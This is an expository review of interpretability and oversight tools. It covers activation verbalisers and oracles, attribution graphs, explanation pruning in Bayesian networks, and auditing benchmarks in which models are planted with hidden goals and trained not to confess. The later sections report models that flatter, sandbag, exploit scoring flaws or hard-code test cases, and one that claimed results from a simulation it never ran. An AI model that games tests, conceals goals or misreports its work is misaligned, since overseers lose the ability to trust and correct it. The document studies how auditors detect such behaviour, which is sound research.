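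General claims about a text's subject were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The developers therefore advise looking for repeated themes. The advice is sensible, but they could test it only on claims about the text, and nobody can check in the same way whether it works for claims about what the model believed.

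### Whose knowledge is it?

Even a true description may come from the wrong place. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined tests that researchers had used to validate earlier describers. In a typical item, the target reads about the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Any capable model knows the answer once it recognises the country. So they gave an ordinary model the text and the question, without the activations. These are its average scores on six sets of questions:

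| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained describer with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained describer with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model with the text only | 64% | 68% |

The describers did no better than the model that saw only the text. In a follow-up, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answered the questions from that reconstruction. This worked about as well as the trained describer on most of the six sets. A describer could therefore score well by recovering the prompt and answering from its own general knowledge.

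To find out whether describers do this, the researchers taught target models about fictional people, including each person's country and favourite food. When the facts fitted what a person's name would suggest, the trained describer got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. When the names and the countries were both made up, it was zero. With the shuffled facts, the describers' answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

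They then trained a describer on the invented facts and tested it on two targets. Its average score over the six kinds of question was 24% on the target that had learned the facts and 27% on the one that had not. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But a describer that was reading the target's knowledge should have scored higher on the target that had learned the facts.

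Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own fictional people, using shuffled facts that the oracle had never seen. On open-weight models, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. Together with the secret-word results, this is good evidence that some information passes from the target's activations into the answers. But an overseer reading a single answer still cannot tell whether it came from the target or the oracle.

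### When a description can beat the transcript

Denamganaï analyses which questions a description could answer better than the transcript can. Suppose the question is whether the user asked about trademarks. The transcript settles it. The model computes its activations from the transcript, and the verbaliser writes its description from the activations, so each step can lose information about the answer but cannot add any:

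I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activations) ≤ I(Y; transcript)

Here Y is the correct answer, and I(Y; X) is the amount of information X contains about Y. For questions of this kind, nobody can do better than a perfect reader of the transcript, although a description might save a busy reader some time.

A description of a model's activations can have an advantage over the transcript when the answer depends on the model's weights, for example when the question is which secret word the model is hiding. The weights affect the activations, so the activations can reveal things about the model that the transcript does not. In principle, someone who knew all the weights could compute the activations from the transcript, just as someone with the cancer network's tables can work out the 24.4% by hand. Nobody can do this for a large neural network without running it, and even then they would have to interpret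 the numbers.

Denamganaï tested both kinds of question on two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For the first kind, a language model acting as judge had to pick a true statement about a conversation out of a lineup with up to eight false versions, each with one or two details changed. Some lineups are easy to guess, so Denamganaï also had the judge read evidence from an unrelated conversation, and reported

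gain = (score − score with unrelated evidence) / (1 − score with unrelated evidence)

With the transcript, the judge's gain was 99.7% for Qwen. With the autoencoder's description, it was 12% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma. With an Activation Oracle's description, it was 19% for Gemma. The judge was much better at matching each description to its conversation from among several. The descriptions conveyed the subject of a conversation but few of the details that would expose a false statement about it.

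For the second kind, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer from B to D, and sometimes it pointed to B, which the model would have chosen anyway. The transcripts look alike, so one has to run the model without the hint to tell the cases apart.

Using the activations, a probe could partly distinguish them, scoring 0.72 and 0.73 on two sets of questions for Qwen and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the autoencoder's descriptions for either model mentioned the hint, and judges who read the descriptions gained at most 8%.

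The explainer that Li, Guo and colleagues trained did far better on a similar task. It exactly predicted the effect of removing a hint in 83% of cases. The models and hints differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the training probably matters most, since that explainer had learned from thousands of questions about hints. An autoencoder mentions a hint only if that helps to rebuild the activations. Information about whether the hint decided the answer may be a very small part of those activations, and even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of their variation unexplained.

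These results come from one publicly released autoencoder per model, and Denamganaï read the activations at only one point in each response. The oracle's only instruction was "Describe this text," and it might have done better if asked directly about the hint.

### Why good reconstruction does not prove what the words mean

Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "rewarded" when it should have written "penalised", and the other way round, and the reconstructor had learned to swap the two words back. The reconstruction would be as good as before, but every reader would be misled. Denamganaï proves this for any consistent rewriting σ that the reconstructor can undo. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

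(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the step on the right is applied first. The two systems rebuild exactly the same activations, so no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words have their ordinary meaning. The similar check on arguments from a Bayesian network avoids this problem because it uses a fixed formula, and nobody trains the formula to fit the explanations.

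Zhang and Turner came close to producing such a case on purpose. They prepared one verbaliser with implausible descriptions instead of ordinary ones. After training, it scored almost the same on reconstruction as the standard version (0.68 against 0.70), but the judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

The autoencoder's developers accept that training could eventually lead to a private code. In some early experiments that skipped the preparation on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The developers found little sign of a code in the finished versions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information does not depend on the exact wording. But a consistent swap of "rewarded" and "penalised"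 could survive all these changes, since the French translation would contain the same swap.

Denamganaï tested for a private code differently, by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from another autoencoder. For Qwen, this reconstructor distinguished true statements from false ones as well as the verbaliser's own reconstructor did. For Gemma, the verbaliser's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than the other one on the original statements, but 18 points worse when the true statements were paraphrased. A private code may therefore make some descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but it does not explain why so many details are missing.

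The developers' best evidence comes from editing the descriptions. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took a description of its activations and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change. If the descriptions had used "reward" to mean penalty and "penalty" to mean reward, the edit should have made odd answers less common.

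This is evidence that a few words carry their ordinary meaning in an artificial setting. Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it using the public version of the model. In a similar experiment with a rhyming poem, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, and the new rhyme appeared only about half the time.

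Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a verbaliser could draw conclusions that go beyond the activations. They expect this to be less of a problem than when a model answers questions about its own transcript, because a verbaliser sees only one activation vector and no question that could suggest an answer. But a verbaliser can still draw on what it learned in training. In the test with the hidden motive, it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the invented Oxford study. One could check for this by having the same verbaliser describe activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If those descriptions also mentioned the study, the information would be coming from the verbaliser.

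## What can be left out when the model is too large to show?

An autoencoder's description of one activation vector runs to four or five short passages, and a language model computes a new vector at every layer for every word it processes. Nobody could read all the descriptions, so we need a way to choose which ones to show. Developers of Bayesian networks faced a smaller version of this problem. INSITE's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Nyberg and colleagues explain every arrow on a path and use hypothetical cases to describe interactions, but they admit that both practices scale poorly. Their interface fades the parts of the network that make little difference, so it needs a rule for identifying those parts.

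### Rules for leaving things out

Lacave and Díez describe several such rules. Under one that Shimony proposed in 1991, a program drops a variable from an explanation if its value x hardly changes how probable the explanation w makes the evidence e:

|P(e | w, x) − P(e | w)| ≤ δ

The developer chooses the tolerance δ. Suppose a biopsy has found cancer, and the explanation is "the patient smokes". The probability of cancer is 3.2% for smokers and 5% for smokers exposed to heavy pollution, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. A tolerance of two points would therefore leave pollution out of the explanation, even though learning that the patient was exposed to heavy pollution lowers the probability that the patient smokes from 83% to 52%. When the evidence is rare, a tolerance in percentage points has to be very small.

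Another rule, from Gámez, leaves out any variable that has its usual value, such as "meningitis: absent". This shortens most medical explanations a great deal, but it can remove everything. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray, the most probable explanation is "low pollution, no cancer". Both values are usual, so the doctor would be told nothing. Gámez found that rules based on relevance or independence worked better when it was hard to say which value was usual.

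Other methods hide detail without discarding it. GeNIe and Analytica let a developer group variables into a submodel, which the user can open or close. Putting smoking and pollution in a closed submodel labelled "risk factors" simplifies the diagram, but the user can't see that one explains away the other until they open it.

Kyrimi and Marsh's three-level method does the same for text. If the only finding in the ASIA network is an abnormal X-ray and the target is lung cancer, the levels would be roughly:

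| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Important findings | The abnormal X-ray supports lung cancer. |
| 2. How they act | It does so through "tuberculosis or cancer". |
| 3. Effect on the variables in between | It raises the probability of "tuberculosis or cancer" from 6% to 58%. |

A busy doctor can stop reading after the first line. But the program still needs a threshold to decide which findings are important enough to include there, and any finding left out of the first level is also left out of the other two.

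### Unlikely but serious conditions

DIAVAL, a program for interpreting heart ultrasound scans, listed a diagnosis only if its probability and its medical importance each passed a threshold, and the user could adjust both thresholds. The program's developer gave each variable an importance score. A narrowed heart valve, for example, scored higher than raised pressure in one of the heart's chambers, which is only a step towards a diagnosis.

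To see why importance matters, suppose a patient has chest pain and a network gives these results:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Importance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 70% | 2 |
| Acid reflux | 20% | 3 |
| Torn aorta | 2% | 10 |

A probability threshold of 10% keeps the muscle and reflux diagnoses but hides the torn aorta, which can kill within hours. An importance threshold of 5, used alone, keeps only the torn aorta. A program that lists only diagnoses that pass both thresholds, as DIAVAL did, would list nothing. The importance score helps only if the user also lowers the probability threshold, for example to 1%.

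It would be safer to give each diagnosis its own probability threshold, set at the point where a doctor would act. That might be 1% for a torn aorta, while the doctor in the earlier example orders a biopsy for cancer at 20%.

### Adapting to the reader

What a program can safely omit also depends on what the reader already knows. In 2002 Lacave and Díez concluded that no explanation method for Bayesian networks took account of the user's knowledge, or even distinguished novices from experts, and that none had tried to hold a dialogue. Their own review, however, includes two partial exceptions. B2, a successor to BANTER, kept a model of the conversation and used it to leave out irrelevant material. The Nice Argument Generator, then still in development, had one Bayesian network for the subject and another for the user's beliefs, and reasoned over the parts they shared.

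In 2020 Hennessy and colleagues found that explanation programs still lacked dialogue. Most filled gaps in fixed sentences, usually in the present tense, which is confusing when the findings date from different times. The researchers also knew of no collection of example explanations for training a more flexible system.

Language models can now hold the conversation and reword an answer for any reader, so the main concern is whether the answer is right. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests them on problems with a known posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-4-31B identified the most probable hypothesis but assigned far too much probability to an alternative. With reasoning, it got the posterior exactly right. On a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the correct model and recognised that it could not solve it exactly, but reported the output of a simulation it had never run.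 When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and got essentially the right answer.

The obvious arrangement is therefore to have Bayesian network software compute the probabilities and the language model handle the conversation. If a doctor typed "What if the X-ray had been negative?", the language model would enter that case in the network and report the result. Nyberg and colleagues call language models the natural next step for wording their explanations, but warn that developers must validate the responses to avoid misrepresenting the network's inferences. A program can easily check the numbers in a response. Checking a sentence such as "the X-ray matters less because the patient smokes" is harder, because the program would first have to translate it into a claim about the network.

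A model that can hold a conversation may still not adapt to its reader. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), researchers asked models to explain Bayesian problems to elementary school students using methods that suit people, such as counting cases or colouring blocks. The models didn't make anything up, but they kept returning to percentages and Bayes' theorem. Current models are much more capable and may do better.

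### How researchers build an attribution graph

A neural network has far more to leave out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a language model to one particular output. In one example the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Drawing the graph takes four steps:

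1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, which do much of the computing in each layer. The substitute has up to millions of *features*, but only about a hundred are active for any one token (a word or part of a word).
2. They run the model on the prompt. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add an *error node* to make up the difference.
3. They hold the model's attention fixed, that is, the pattern of which earlier tokens it takes information from. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions, which become the arrows.
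4. They calculate how much each node influences the output, and delete the least influential nodes and arrows.

For the last step, they ignore the signs of the arrows and scale the ones entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled arrows, the total influence of every node on every other is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct effects, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Because signs don't count, two strong features that cancel each other out both stay in the graph, whereas BANTER would have treated their paths as unimportant.

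The graph for "DAG" shows three main paths. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying the word's first letter, and these lead to features for saying "DAG". To test this, the researchers reversed the features for each word in the original model, and the features for saying its first letter weakened as expected. Across the graphs, one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off in the model. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each one has to be tested separately by experiment.

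### How much the graph leaves out

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how the graph shrinks as they prune harder:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

*Completeness* is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes a reader can inspect, with more weight on influential nodes. Deleted nodes count as error nodes. A stricter measure, the *replacement score*, is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node.

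*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best method, applied to Qwen3-8B, had a completeness score of 0.90 before pruning but a replacement score of only 0.62, so 38% of the influence came from error nodes that nobody can interpret. The two scores differ because losses multiply from step to step. If readable nodes supply 90% of the input at each of five steps, only 59% of the influence is readable from start to finish.

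A higher replacement score can mean a larger graph, with more to read. Zhuo and colleagues compared four methods, and the one that reproduced the model's computations worst had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its using more features. They also tested only prompts on which the model predicted the right token, but an overseer is more likely to want a graph for a wrong answer.

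Some omissions do not show up in either score:

- The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to those tokens. The word "National" has little influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to direct attention.
- The substitute can merge repeated steps. For a question about Copenhagen, a version with a separate substitute for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. The standard version hid this.
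- Researchers may limit the graph before they prune it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.
- The simplified diagrams in publications show what the researchers find most noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these explain, because they often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features for recognising a maths problem.

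The last of these matters most to readers, who usually look only at the simplified diagram. It has the same weakness as printing only one or two of Sevilla's arguments, but here nobody has calculated the resulting error.

### Testing an omission by running the model

The most direct way to test whether information can be left out of an explanation is to remove it from the model and see whether the model still works. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* with a model that writes a block of text by revising the whole block, usually 12 to 16 times. Between revisions, the model passes on a draft and, for each position in it, a list of numbers that people cannot read directly.

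The researchers limited each list to information about a few candidate tokens. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the original's performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. A reader who sees only those candidates therefore sees nearly everything the model needs for such tasks.

This is much better evidence that the rest is unimportant than a developer's judgement. But average performance would barely change if the discarded information mattered in only one case in 10,000, and a 3% threshold would hide the torn aorta. Engels and colleagues also distinguish understanding each intermediate state, which their test supports, from understanding the process that connects them. That process is harder to understand in this model than in an ordinary language model, because any token can change at any revision and later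 words can influence earlier ones.

### Who names the nodes?

Someone has to work out what each feature in an attribution graph represents, usually by looking at texts that activate it and tokens it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Human experts also worked out the final diagrams in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

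This is slow, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automatic grouping to reduce the work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all of it. Their program groups features that respond to the same words and have similar effects on the output. One language model then describes each group, and another uses only the description to predict which words activate the group or which tokens it promotes. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

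They compared the program's labels with human ones on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" These are the average scores for eight groups of features:

| What the label describes | Human labels | Program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tokens that the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The program did at least as well on average, though the comparison may favour it because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. But it did much worse on some groups. Its label for the words that activate the "say Austin" group scored 0.44, while the human label scored 0.67.

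For the promoted tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 both writes the descriptions and makes the predictions. Nobody trained it to communicate with itself, so it is unlikely to use a private code, which is a risk with autoencoders. But it could make the same mistake in both roles. After the scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the winning descriptions into a summary for people, which Arora and colleagues did not score.

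### Do the tools help auditors?

An overseer wants these tools to reveal faults that ordinary testing would miss. Researchers can check whether they do by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. In another, auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests. Such exercises are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards.

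*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a hidden behaviour such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. All had further training not to confess.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

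| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Another AI writes varied openings, and the model continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| Another AI writes varied prompts, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes varied prompts and the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program had with the model | 30.9% |
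| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, but five others, including Activation Oracles, read or change its activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the corresponding models trained on example conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

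The tools that read activations sometimes revealed what chat had missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a tool that lists active features, and 14 with an Activation Oracle. Two of the tools that use varied prompts did slightly better, with 15 each.

These results do not show that looking inside models is useless. The agent was a small model by today's standards, and stronger ones may use the tools better. The best tool had an advantage on models trained on documents, because continuing plain text is close to what they were trained to do. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The scoring was lenient for every tool. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor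 would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

### Who checks a summary that another model wrote?

The separate auditing program, Petri, held 106 test conversations with each model and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 that it rated most concerning or bizarre. The investigator could also open the full conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that had only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

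The summaries helped agents find some behaviours but made others harder to find. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with the summaries found that a model deferred to users even when the users were wrong, compared with 17 runs for agents with chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so a summary could describe every conversation accurately and still give an agent no reason to ask about animals.

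An accurate summary can also fail because the reader misinterprets it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A list of its active features offered a clue by mentioning the problems' input and output formats, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the cheating.

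Sheshadri and colleagues could identify these failures because they had planted the behaviours and knew what the summaries should have led to. An overseer looking for a fault that nobody planted has no known answer to compare against, but could still read a random sample of the conversations that the summary left out. This would show whether the summary omitted common problems, though probably not rare ones.
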